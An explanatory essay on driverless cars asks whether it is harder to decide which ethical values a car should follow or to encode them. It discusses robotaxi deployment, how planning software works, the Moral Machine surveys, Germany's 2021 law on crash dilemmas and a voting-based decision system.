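# Driverless cars: is it harder to encode ethical values or to decide which values are right?

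## The two tasks, and how a driverless car chooses what to do

A driverless car steers, accelerates and brakes without a driver, so its software has to prioritize some things over others, such as a pedestrian's safety over a passenger's time. Writers disagree about whether it is harder to decide what those priorities should be or to get a car to act on them. In *Self-driving cars*, a report for the Associated Press, Pritchard (2014) called it "relatively easy" to write code for a car's response to a sudden dilemma and called deciding on the response "the hard part". Scientific American's *Driverless Cars Will Face Moral Dilemmas*, which in 2016 included a reply from the Carnegie Mellon engineer Raj Rajkumar, described the main challenge as gathering and processing data fast enough to avoid danger in the first place.

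Both articles were about crash dilemmas, in which harm is unavoidable and the car's choice affects who suffers it. But they defined the two tasks differently. Pritchard assumed that future cars would have "near-perfect perception", which leaves the code with little to do except carry out a response that somebody has already chosen. In the Scientific American article, perception was most of the work of encoding. A reader could accept both claims. Finding where they conflict requires knowing how a driverless car gets from detecting a shape to turning the wheel.

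### Where driverless cars run in late 2026

Robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are common in some cities and absent from most. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* put the world fleet in 2025 at 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities, with commercial service mainly in China and the United States and some in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The fleet has grown since. In its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the Chinese operator Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, more than a third of the agency's world total for 2025. Baidu (2026) says its Apollo Go service covers 30 cities, but it may not offer driverless rides in all of them, since it is still testing in London. Alphabet's Waymo operates in 15 U.S. cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners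 of L.A. County* (2026).

Europe is behind on driverless cars. Germany still tests them with safety staff on board, as inSüdthüringen's *Autonomes Fahren* reported in November, and Pony AI's driverless rides in Zagreb are a trial for invited passengers.

Even where a driverless service is well established, it can lose access to roads it already uses. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, the department's main complaint was that the cars kept driving into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them, but kept operating on city streets. It was the company's second withdrawal from freeways that year. Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis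 Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that Waymo had recalled 3,871 taxis in June because they might drive at highway speed into lanes closed for construction.

### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually describe automated driving as four steps: perceiving, predicting, planning and controlling. Suppose a driverless car is approaching a cyclist from behind on a two-lane street.

A driverless car first has to perceive what is around it. Dnistran writes that Waymo's cars carry cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses) and drive in areas the company has already mapped. Software combines the readings into a list of the things around the car, each with a type, size, position and speed, such as a bicycle with a rider, 20 metres ahead, moving at 15 km/h. Every entry is an estimate, and some are wrong.

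Predicting means working out where each of those things may be over the next several seconds. The cyclist will probably carry straight on, but might swing out around a parked van or turn across the road without signalling. The software typically tracks several of these possible futures and assigns each a probability, because a manoeuvre that is safe in the most likely future can be a bad one in the second most likely.

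In the next step, planning, software called the planner chooses the car's path and speed. Behind the cyclist it might have three candidates: stay back at 15 km/h, pass now with two wheels over the centre line, or wait to pass until an oncoming van has gone by. The planner rejects any candidate that would break a fixed limit, compares the rest and picks one. A fraction of a second later it repeats this with fresh estimates. In the last step, controlling, software turns the chosen path into a steering angle and an amount of power or braking, and corrects for wind, slope and a wet surface as the car moves.

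All this takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. This is one reason the people who build these systems might worry about processing speed before moral philosophy.

Priorities are easiest to see in planning. Passing a cyclist now and passing later may both be legal and physically possible, but passing now saves the passenger a few seconds, while waiting gives the cyclist more margin. Priorities also affect perception, which comes before planning. Engineers have to set how sure the software must be before it treats a faint shape as a person. If the threshold is too low, the car brakes for shadows, but if it is too high, the car will eventually miss somebody.

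How the planner compares possible paths depends on how the company built it. In hand-written planning, engineers write the limits and the criteria for comparing paths, often as a cost function, a formula that gives each path a score. The planner then picks the path with the lowest score. Anyone with access to the code can look up how much clearance the car tries to leave a cyclist and change the number.

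In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns sensor data into a path or directly into controls. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Training roughly means adjusting a very large set of numbers inside the network until its output resembles what the drivers in the footage did. The clearance the car leaves then depends on the clearance those drivers left, and no single number in the network sets it.

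Many designs fall in between, with learned perception and prediction feeding a planner that people wrote. Training can also go beyond imitation. Pony AI trains its driving software further in simulated traffic, where the software repeats difficult scenes and the training adjusts its choices based on the results.

### One value, four tasks

A value is a priority that a driving choice expresses. "Give cyclists room" is among the least controversial values in driving, so it is a fair example to follow from start to finish.

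**Deciding** is settling which values the car should act on. Suppose a car 2 metres wide comes up behind a cyclist in a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the cyclist's outer elbow is 1 metre from the kerb. If the car passes with a gap of 1.5 metres, its far side will be 4.5 metres from the kerb, which is 1 metre over the centre line. So the car either waits, which delays its passenger and everyone queueing behind, or crosses the line, which puts a little risk on anyone coming the other way. Whoever decides, whether a company, a legislature or perhaps the passenger, has to rank the cyclist's safety against the passenger's hurry and the safety of oncoming traffic, and can do so without any knowledge of software.

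**Specifying** a value means stating it so exactly that it determines an action in every situation it covers. Specifying "giving cyclists room" requires choosing a distance, deciding whether to measure it from the elbow, the wheel or the edge of a trailer, and deciding whether it should grow with speed. The rule also has to cover a cyclist waiting at a red light and a person pushing a bicycle along the gutter. On a long street with steady oncoming traffic, if the car must leave 1.5 metres and may not cross the line into traffic, it can only crawl behind the bicycle to the far end, which may or may not be what someone who wanted cyclists to have room intended.

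**Implementing** is building hardware and software that act on the specification on real roads. The car has to detect a cyclist at dusk in the rain, and locate the cyclist's elbow as well as the bicycle. Suppose perception can be off by 20 centimetres and the car can drift 10 centimetres from its planned path. A planner that aims for 1.5 metres of clearance will then sometimes leave only 1.2. To be sure of 1.5, it has to aim for 1.8, which moves the car another 30 centimetres into the opposite lane. These errors therefore leave less room for oncoming drivers, an effect nobody considered when settling on the value. In an end-to-end system, engineers have no distance to enter, so they might instead train the network on footage of drivers who leave plenty of space.

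**Verifying** is showing that the finished car acts on the intended value. Suppose testers record a car passing cyclists 1,000 times, and it leaves at least 1.5 metres every time. If the car passes too close with probability *p* each time, and the passes are independent, the chance of recording no close passes is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 passes in 1,000 are too close. A fleet that overtakes 10,000 cyclists a day could still make nearly 30 close passes daily. The estimate also assumes that future passes will resemble the test passes, which may not have included cases such as a child wobbling on a first bicycle.

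A car can also meet a numerical specification without achieving the value behind it. It could leave 1.5 metres every time it overtakes a cyclist, but follow two metres behind the cyclist for a minute beforehand. That would meet the specification, but few cyclists would say the car had given them room.

Encoding means getting a car to act on a chosen value. It clearly includes implementing and verifying, but specifying is harder to classify. An engineer who sets the gap for passing a cyclist at 1.5 metres instead of 1 is setting a parameter, but is also deciding how much risk to oncoming traffic to accept for the cyclist's safety. Whichever task includes specifying, encoding or deciding, becomes much bigger as a result. Some of the disagreement over which task is harder may therefore be about how to classify specifying.

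### Three meanings of "harder"

The word "harder" is ambiguous. It can mean that a task takes more people, money or years, that success is more difficult to recognise, or that the task may be impossible even in principle.

A translator is asked to translate a 1,200-page novel and a four-line comic verse that depends on a pun. The client wants the verse to keep its rhyme, plain meaning and pun. The novel takes more effort, since it will take years and the verse an afternoon. It is also harder to tell whether the novel's translation succeeds, because critics can argue for decades about whether it caught the original's tone, while anyone who knows both languages can check four lines in a minute. But people do translate long novels, and the verse may be impossible to translate because the second language may have no word with both of the pun's meanings. So two people can give different answers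 to "which is harder?" without contradicting each other, if one means the effort required or the difficulty of judging success and the other means whether the task can be done at all.

The task that takes more effort can also be the one whose result is easier to judge. Retyping the novel takes months, but a proofreader can check the copy line by line against the original. Writing a blurb for the back cover takes an hour, and two editors may never agree on whether it is good.

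Comparing the effort the two tasks take would mean weighing engineers, test miles and money against hearings, surveys, votes and court cases, with no obvious common unit. It is also hard to tell when either task has succeeded. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about self-driving cars, told Pritchard that "no one has a good answer for how safe is safe enough", so people who settle on a level of caution have no agreed standard to check it against. On the encoding side, Waymo went back to the freeways after its June recall, presumably because it thought the cars were ready, and in November three of them drove into a construction zone.

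Repeated failure at either task does not prove that it is impossible. To prove that encoding a value is impossible, someone would have to show, for example, that no finite rule can cover everything that happens on a road, and that a car could not act on the value without such a rule. To prove that deciding which values are right is impossible, they would have to show that no right set of values exists, or that people could never know they had found it. Both of these claims depend on what makes a value right.

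## What makes a value the right one

Suppose a driverless car with one passenger comes round a bend and there are ten people on the road, too close for it to stop. It can hit them, or swerve into a concrete wall and probably kill its passenger. An engineer who wants the car to do the right thing could mean any of three things by "right".

If she wanted the answer that is true whatever anyone thinks, she would turn to philosophical argument. If she wanted the answer that people agree on, she would turn to surveys. If she wanted the answer that a legitimate authority, such as an elected parliament, has adopted, she would turn to the statute book.

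For some questions, only one of these standards seems to matter. Driving on the left is right only where the government has chosen that side. But most people who call slavery wrong mean that it was wrong even where the law allowed it and most voters accepted it. People disagree about which of these examples the car on the bend resembles more.

### Right because it is true

Moral realists hold that a claim such as "the car should swerve" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. If the claim is true, the car should swerve even in a country where every resident would rather it didn't.

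Realists think there is a fact about what the car should do, but they can still disagree about what it is. One might argue that ten deaths are worse than one, so the car should swerve. Another might add that the passenger chose to travel by car and benefits from the trip, so the passenger should bear its risks. A third might argue that the car should stay on course because the company owes its passenger special protection, as a doctor owes more to a patient than to a stranger.

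Anti-realists deny that there is such a fact, but in different ways. Expressivists think that someone who says the car should swerve is expressing an attitude rather than reporting a fact. Error theorists think the speaker is trying to report a fact but failing, because no such fact exists. Relativists think the claim can be true, but only by the standards of some society. If relativists are right, an engineer who wants to know what a car in Munich should do has to find out what people in Munich accept, so she is back to looking for agreement.

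One common argument against realism starts from disagreement. Philosophers have argued about cases like this one for decades, and many who know the same facts and have nothing to gain from either answer still disagree. According to this argument, if there were a discoverable truth, careful people would mostly have found it by now, so either there is no truth or nobody can discover it.

The argument from disagreement relies on a weak assumption, that careful people would have found the truth by now. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which was true the whole time. Philosophers also disagree just as persistently about whether moral realism is correct. If lasting disagreement meant that there was no truth, there would be no truth about realism either, and anti-realists could not claim to be right.

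An anti-realist can answer that mathematicians at least agreed on what a proof would look like, whereas moral philosophers also disagree about method. When a principle clashes with a strong intuition about a case, some give up the principle and others distrust the intuition. This difference from mathematics makes the moral disagreement harder to end. But there can be a right answer even if people lack a shared way of finding it.

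Lasting disagreement among philosophers is good evidence that a carmaker can't settle the question by waiting for them to agree, but only weak evidence that there is no right answer. If truth is the standard, a company could quickly choose the right values and never be able to confirm that they are right.

### Right because people agree

Agreement is easier to observe than moral truth, since researchers can ask people what they think. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize casualties), the same participants gave a median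 answer of 85.

In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose as the number saved increased towards 100. In the third, participants approved less when they imagined a family member in the car with them than when they imagined riding alone, but the average moral rating was still above the middle of the scale.

So far, people seem to agree that the car on the bend should hit the wall, but the researchers also asked which car they would buy. In the third survey, participants rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative to minimize casualties at a median of 19 out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The version that killed its own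 passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for a car they would buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone is safer if all cars minimize casualties, but each person is safer still if everyone else's car does so and their own protects them. Governments often make the cooperative choice compulsory in such situations, as some do with vaccination, but the participants didn't want that either. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario, even when a car could save ten people. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

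The researchers concluded that requiring cars to minimize casualties, even by sacrificing their passengers, could cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would put off buying a safer technology. In a hypothetical case, driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and the requirement would prevent another 10. If the requirement delayed the cars by a month, about 83 people would die whom the cars would have saved, and the requirement would take more than eight years to save that many.

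A company that wants to act on what people agree on therefore has a problem, because the participants' answers depended on the question. Most thought the moral choice was for the car to hit the wall, but they leaned towards buying the car that hits the pedestrians, and most didn't want the law to enforce the sacrifice.

Survey answers also depend on whose point of view respondents take. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports an experiment in which participants judged such cases from different perspectives. Those who took the pedestrian's view were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's view were the least. Every group became more willing as the number of pedestrians saved increased, but those who took the passenger's view remained the most reluctant even at the most extreme ratios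 of pedestrians to passengers.

People may also judge machines and humans by different standards. In the fifth of the 2015 surveys, participants rated the sacrifice as about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. But *Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports that participants always judged a human driver's action as more justified than the same action by a driverless car. If that result holds up, people may not accept a driverless car that copies what they would accept from a human driver.

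The 2015 surveys have limits of their own. The participants were online workers who received 25 cents each and weren't necessarily representative of Americans. They answered as possible buyers when almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car. They might still avoid a service they knew would sacrifice them, but few are likely to know how their taxi would behave in a crash.

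### What the Moral Machine measured

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest attempt to find out what people want from driverless cars. A website collected 39.61 million decisions about crash dilemmas from users in 233 countries and territories. For each decision, the user saw two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, with one group of one to five characters dying in each. Users answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture.

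The researchers varied nine things across these crashes:

- whether the characters were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their gender
- their fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

Each session had 13 crashes, 12 of which software drew from about 26 million possibilities. Because the features varied at once, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice across different combinations of the others. They expressed each effect as a difference in the chance of being spared. The difference between young and old characters was 0.49, which means that if exactly one of two groups survives, the young group survives about three times in four.

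The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. So most users would presumably send the car on the bend into the wall, mainly because ten people are on the road and only slightly because they are on foot.

Nearly half a million users also filled in a survey about themselves. None of the six characteristics the researchers examined (age, education, gender, income, politics and religion) reversed any preference. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for instance, though the preference was stronger among women.

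Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consisted of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, which also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

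Some of these differences were related to other facts about the countries. People in individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger group. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The researchers attributed this to living where fewer people follow the rules and punishment is weaker. In countries with more economic inequality, people treated rich and poor characters less equally.

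These patterns make it less likely that users clicked at random, but they don't make the users representative. The users chose to visit the site, and the researchers describe them as close to a tech-savvy population interested in driverless cars. Users also knew for certain from the pictures that a character was a child and would die, whereas a real car has only estimates of both.

If agreement makes a value right, the clusters raise the question of whose agreement counts. A car that crosses a border might have to change how much weight it gives to a child's life. A worldwide average would avoid that, but it would go against the views of the countries furthest from it.

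Few researchers in this field claim that a majority makes a value right, though some have used Moral Machine answers to compute what a car should do. According to *How does the method change what we measure?*, such studies are not meant as a blueprint for how cars behave. Awad and colleagues argued that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, it would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to adopt the cars. By this argument, a value needs public agreement to work in practice, which is a weaker claim than saying that agreement makes it right.

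*Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach, in which researchers combine lay people's intuitions with expert judgement. This might filter out prejudice, but the experts need a reason for following the public on some questions and overruling it on others, and public agreement can't be that reason.

### Did people want equal treatment all along?

The Moral Machine gave users no way to answer that a car should ignore gender. When a man was on one side and a woman on the other, the user had to choose which of them would die. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this format made people look more willing to discriminate than they were.

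To test this, they split 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose whom the car should save, as on the website, and answered much as the website's users had. The other group could also choose to have the car treat both lives equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of the first group saved women, but 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. When the choice was between children and elderly people, about 80% of the second group chose equal treatment, even though age had produced one of the strongest preferences on the website.

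Bigman and Gray imagined that the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. They argued that the results might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted cars to discriminate by race. They thought the same caution should apply to age, gender and status.

The Moral Machine's researchers replied in the same issue of Nature that Bigman and Gray's wording favoured the third option. The first two options mentioned killing, for example killing children to save elderly people, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that it would be equally accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still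 wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But according to the reply, support for equal treatment on half of the questions was at least 16 percentage points lower than with the original wording.

The reply also included unpublished data from the website. After the 13 crashes, users could adjust a slider for each of the nine features, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender and fitness, but not for age, the number of lives or whether pedestrians were obeying the law. The two sets of answers clearly differed only on status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the crashes but set the slider to equal treatment.

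Neither side's method is neutral. Each slider started at a position that software had estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where the user left it. Bigman and Gray's main samples were closer to the general population, but their results changed with the wording. Both methods suggest that most people want the car to ignore gender, fitness and status. On age, they conflict so much that nobody should claim to know what the public wants.

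Repeating the original experiment wouldn't settle this. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark designed to replicate the Moral Machine. Such studies can show whether people keep making the same choices, but if participants still have to pick a victim, they can't say that they would rather the car ignored the differences between potential victims. Bigman and Gray's second study repeated the equal-treatment result, but a replication by an independent team would be more convincing.

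The dispute matters less for the car on the bend. In Bigman and Gray's first study, equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save many people rather than few, and users of the sliders also favoured saving more lives. So people asked in several different ways mostly say that the number of lives saved should matter, though they don't want to buy a car that follows this rule.

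### Right because an authority adopted it

A parliament can vote on a value without waiting for philosophers or the public to agree. If its members hold office legitimately and follow the proper procedure, the value they adopt is in a sense the right one for cars in that country, at least until they change the law.

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which first met in September 2016 and published 20 rules in June 2017. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and the other members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, consumer and motoring representatives, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

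Several of the rules are about crash dilemmas:

- **Rule 5** requires designers to prevent dilemmas from arising in the first place, for example by limiting where the cars drive.
- **Rule 7** puts human life above animals and property.
- **Rule 8** accepts that a genuine choice between lives depends on the situation, and that nobody can program an answer that is beyond ethical question.
- **Rule 9** prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, and prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also states that people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

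Rule 9 conflicts with the Moral Machine's preference for the young and fits Bigman and Gray's result. It is harder to apply to the car on the bend. Reducing the number of injuries favours steering into the wall, as does the last part of the rule if pedestrians count as not involved in creating the risk. But the ban on offsetting victims seems to rule out killing the passenger on the grounds that ten is more than one.

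The Ethics Commission explained the difference by when the decision is made. In a 2006 case about a law for shooting down hijacked aircraft, the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The victims in a hijacking are already known, whereas nobody knows who will be in which position when a programmer writes a car's software. The commission thought that minimizing casualties could then be justified, provided it lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed.

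Suppose eleven people will be involved in the crash on the bend, and each is equally likely to be the passenger. Each person's chance of dying is 10 in 11 if the car protects its passenger and 1 in 11 if it swerves, so all eleven would choose the car that swerves. But this result depends on the equal chances. Someone who takes a robotaxi everywhere and never walks is much more likely to be in the car, and could be safer with one that protects its passenger. Whether the commission's condition holds therefore depends partly on how much each person rides and walks.

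The commission accepted only part of this argument. It rejected the conclusion that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others. Its example was a car on a hillside road that could drive over a cliff or head towards children at play. It argued that a driver could choose to accept death, but that a programmer who made that choice for the driver would take away the driver's freedom to decide. The commission allowed that the answer might be different when several lives are already in immediate danger and all that matters is saving as many as possible. Its members could not agree on that point and recommended further study.

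### What the 2021 law requires

In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021, parliament passed the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, which added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act.

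Section 1e requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one thing or another, the system must consider how important each is, with human life as the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not give weight to personal characteristics.

In some crashes, the right value is clear enough. A car that can hit either a parked van or a person must hit the van. If it must hit either a child or a pensioner, it must not spare the child for being younger. The ban on using personal characteristics applies when danger to life is unavoidable, so it doesn't seem to stop a car from slowing down more for a child on the pavement than for an adult, since children are more likely to run out.

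The car on the bend is an unclear case. The aim of reducing harm suggests that ten deaths are worse than one, but Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, find it unclear whether the law allows the number of people to count. They think it plausible that the law follows the commission, on which Lütge served, and the constitutional court in refusing to offset lives against one another. They also note that the law doesn't define "personal characteristics". A pedestrian's age is presumably one, but crossing against a red light is less obviously one. *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars* refers to the law's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

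The German federal government's bill and the final law differ in one detail about passengers. Both require the car to enter a "minimal-risk" state in certain situations, such as when it reaches the limits of what it can handle. The bill defined this as the state that gives other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety. The final version, as Kriebitz and colleagues quote it, adds the people in the car, but the definition doesn't rank their safety above or below anyone else's.

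### Closed in law, open in philosophy

The German parliament has decided that a car may not favour a child over a pensioner in an unavoidable crash, so an engineer in Munich doesn't need a theory of morality to know that this is forbidden.

A philosopher can accept all of this and still think the law is wrong. She might argue that a child who dies loses sixty more years of life than a pensioner does, and that a car should take this into account. Someone else might reply that a person's claim to protection doesn't shrink with age. Both understand what the law requires, so quoting it can't settle their disagreement. If parliament changed the law, their reasons would be as good or bad as before.

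A legal answer also applies only within its jurisdiction. Germany's rule doesn't bind robotaxis in San Francisco or Wuhan, and British law relies on a general comparison with a careful and competent human driver. If there is a truth about whether age matters, it presumably doesn't vary from country to country.

How hard it is to decide on a value therefore depends heavily on the standard the decision must meet. Parliament took a few months to turn the 2021 bill into law, although the commission had started work on the ethics more than four years earlier. By contrast, nobody can say when philosophers will agree about age.

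Philosophers have not settled whether the car on the bend should hit the wall, and Kriebitz and colleagues think German law doesn't clearly settle it either. They argue that the public sector should decide, because companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so. Until a parliament or court decides, whether the car swerves or carries on will depend on software that a company wrote.

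## The argument that deciding is harder

Between 2014 and 2016, several journalists and academics suggested that writing this software would be easy compared with deciding what it should do. None of them set out the whole argument, but between them they supplied three premises:

1. Once people have chosen a response to a crash dilemma, coding it is easy.
2. No response commands agreement.
3. Software needs exact instructions, so a driverless car can't run on the vague principles that people get by with.

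The conclusion is that deciding is the harder part.

The first premise comes from the press. Newman (2014) wrote in Time's *How to Make Driverless Cars Behave* that once cars had better sensors, "the actual programming should be easy". Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer whose group had built tools for coding moral priorities into cars, told him that these were mathematical problems engineers could describe and solve. Pritchard made a similar claim for the Associated Press five months later, and Kirkpatrick repeated it in *The Moral Challenges of Driverless Cars* (Communications of the ACM, 2015).

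The second premise comes from the same articles. Jeffrey Miller, who develops driverless software at the University of Southern California, told Pritchard that no rule about whom to hit would get "100 percent buy-in". Gerdes said that nobody really knew which ethical framework was right.

The third premise is that people have to make their values "clear and consistent" before they can put them into machines. Joshua Greene, a Harvard philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued this in a commentary in Science alongside the 2016 survey paper by Bonnefon and colleagues, according to Science News' *Moral dilemma could put brakes on driverless cars*.

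The argument needs this premise because disagreement alone doesn't force anyone to decide. Human drivers disagree about whom they would hit, but they get their licences without answering the question. If Greene is right, a carmaker can't leave it open.

### How a car could choose by vote

The best evidence for the first premise is a working program that chooses between the possible outcomes of a crash. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They built it from the Moral Machine's data, which held 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, and treated those people as voters.

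The researchers described each outcome by 22 features. Two of these were whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians and whether they were crossing legally. The other 20 were the numbers of each type of character, such as male athletes, pregnant women and dogs.

Software used each voter's choices to estimate how much weight that voter gave to each feature. To score an outcome for that voter, the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model treats the outcome with the higher score as only the more likely choice. If outcome *x* scores *s* points more than outcome *z*, the voter prefers *x* with probability Φ(*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows.

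Suppose a car must kill either three adults or one child, and three people vote on which. Ann and Ben score each adult's death −1 and a child's −1.5. The two outcomes then score −3 and −1.5, a difference of 1.5. Since Φ(1.5) is 0.93, Ann and Ben would each choose the child's death 93% of the time. Cara scores an adult's death −1 and a child's −7, so she would almost always choose the adults' deaths. Averaged over the three voters, the child's death gets 62% of the vote.

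A car with a split second to act can't run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged the voters' weights into a single set in advance. In the example, the average weight for a child is −3.33. The three adults' deaths together score −3, so the car hits the adults. Averaging reversed the vote because Cara's weight is so extreme.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often this happened with the real data by comparing the averaged model with an estimate of the full vote in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two gave the same outcome 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

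They also showed that the car's designers wouldn't have to choose a voting rule. Usually the winner of a vote can depend on the rule. Plurality voting counts only first choices, while the Borda count gives points for every place in a ranking. But the researchers proved that with their averaged model, the outcome with the highest score wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because someone ranked it higher. These conditions are mild, and plurality and the Borda count both meet them.

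In a crash, then, the car only has to score each available outcome and choose the one with the highest score, which a competent programmer could code in an afternoon.

The 98.2% figure compares two calculations based on the same estimated preferences, so it doesn't show that the car would do what voters want. The researchers couldn't test that, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would choose collectively. Instead, they tested the learning step on invented voters whose preferences they knew. The estimated preferences led to the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. The real voters made only about 14 comparisons each. The researchers expected much of the error to cancel out across so many people, and they cite later work that improved predictions by pooling information between voters.

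None of this weakens the first premise much. If the weights are wrong, the mistake is about what people want, and the code that applies the weights is as simple as before.

### What the easy code leaves out

A more serious problem for the first premise is that the voting system starts from a finished description of the crash. The example specifies that there are three adults and one child, and that whoever the car hits will die. On a real road, the car would have to work this out from sensor readings. It would also have to establish that it had no technical way to avoid the crash and that the law didn't dictate a response, since Noothigattu and colleagues intend the system only for such cases.

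Like Pritchard, other journalists assumed that engineers would solve perception. Newman wrote that programming would be easy once sensors improved, and noted that Google's cars of 2014 couldn't tell an elderly person from a child. Kirkpatrick called deciding the most difficult part only after assuming that engineers would eventually overcome the technical challenges. Earlier in Kirkpatrick's article, the philosopher Patrick Lin had pointed out that many crash scenarios are hard because the car is unsure what an object is or how many people are involved. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* makes a similar point more formally, describing a system that must choose its actions with incomplete knowledge of its environment.

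Uncertainty also creates new questions about values. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm. Suppose a car must choose between a 20% chance of killing a cyclist and a certain broken leg for its passenger. The voters' weights don't cover broken legs. An engineer could multiply the weight for a cyclist's death by 0.2, but that assumes, without evidence from the voters, that a 20% chance of death is exactly a fifth as bad as a certain one.

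A defender of the first premise could reply that the assumption of perfect perception is deliberate, because it shows what remains when the engineers have done everything they can. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which builds on the voting system, supports this reply. It starts from the observation that ethical decisions are difficult even with complete information about the situation.

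That is a good reason to think that deciding is hard, but not that it is harder than encoding, because the assumption leaves out most of the work of encoding. The first premise is true of the last few lines of code, which pick an outcome from a list. To extend it to the whole car, someone would have to show that producing the list is easy too.

### Deciding without full agreement

Miller was surely right that no rule would get 100 percent buy-in, but no speed limit gets it either. If the second premise means only that some people will object, it is true of almost every law, and parliaments still pass laws. Disagreement would make deciding unusually hard only if people had no acceptable way to settle it.

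Some of the disagreement looks hard to resolve. Pritchard describes a car whose sensors can tell a motorcyclist with a helmet from one without. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably do less harm, but it would penalize the rider who took precautions. Better sensors make this dilemma possible, so engineers can't remove it by improving them. Surveys also suggest that individual people hold conflicting views, since many approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers but would rather ride in cars that don't.

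Lin told Communications of the ACM that society could reasonably have a say in the rules, "but good luck in arriving at any consensus". In the same article, Jonathan Handel, a computer scientist turned lawyer, proposed seeking agreement on a procedure instead of an answer. Manufacturers would present crash scenarios to a review board, explain how their cars would respond and document the programmers' reasons. People who disagree about the helmet could still accept the board's ruling, much as they accept a court's.

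Voting is another such procedure. Noothigattu and colleagues regard the lack of agreed ethical principles as arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and propose getting around it by counting opinions. Their paper therefore supports the first premise but weakens the second.

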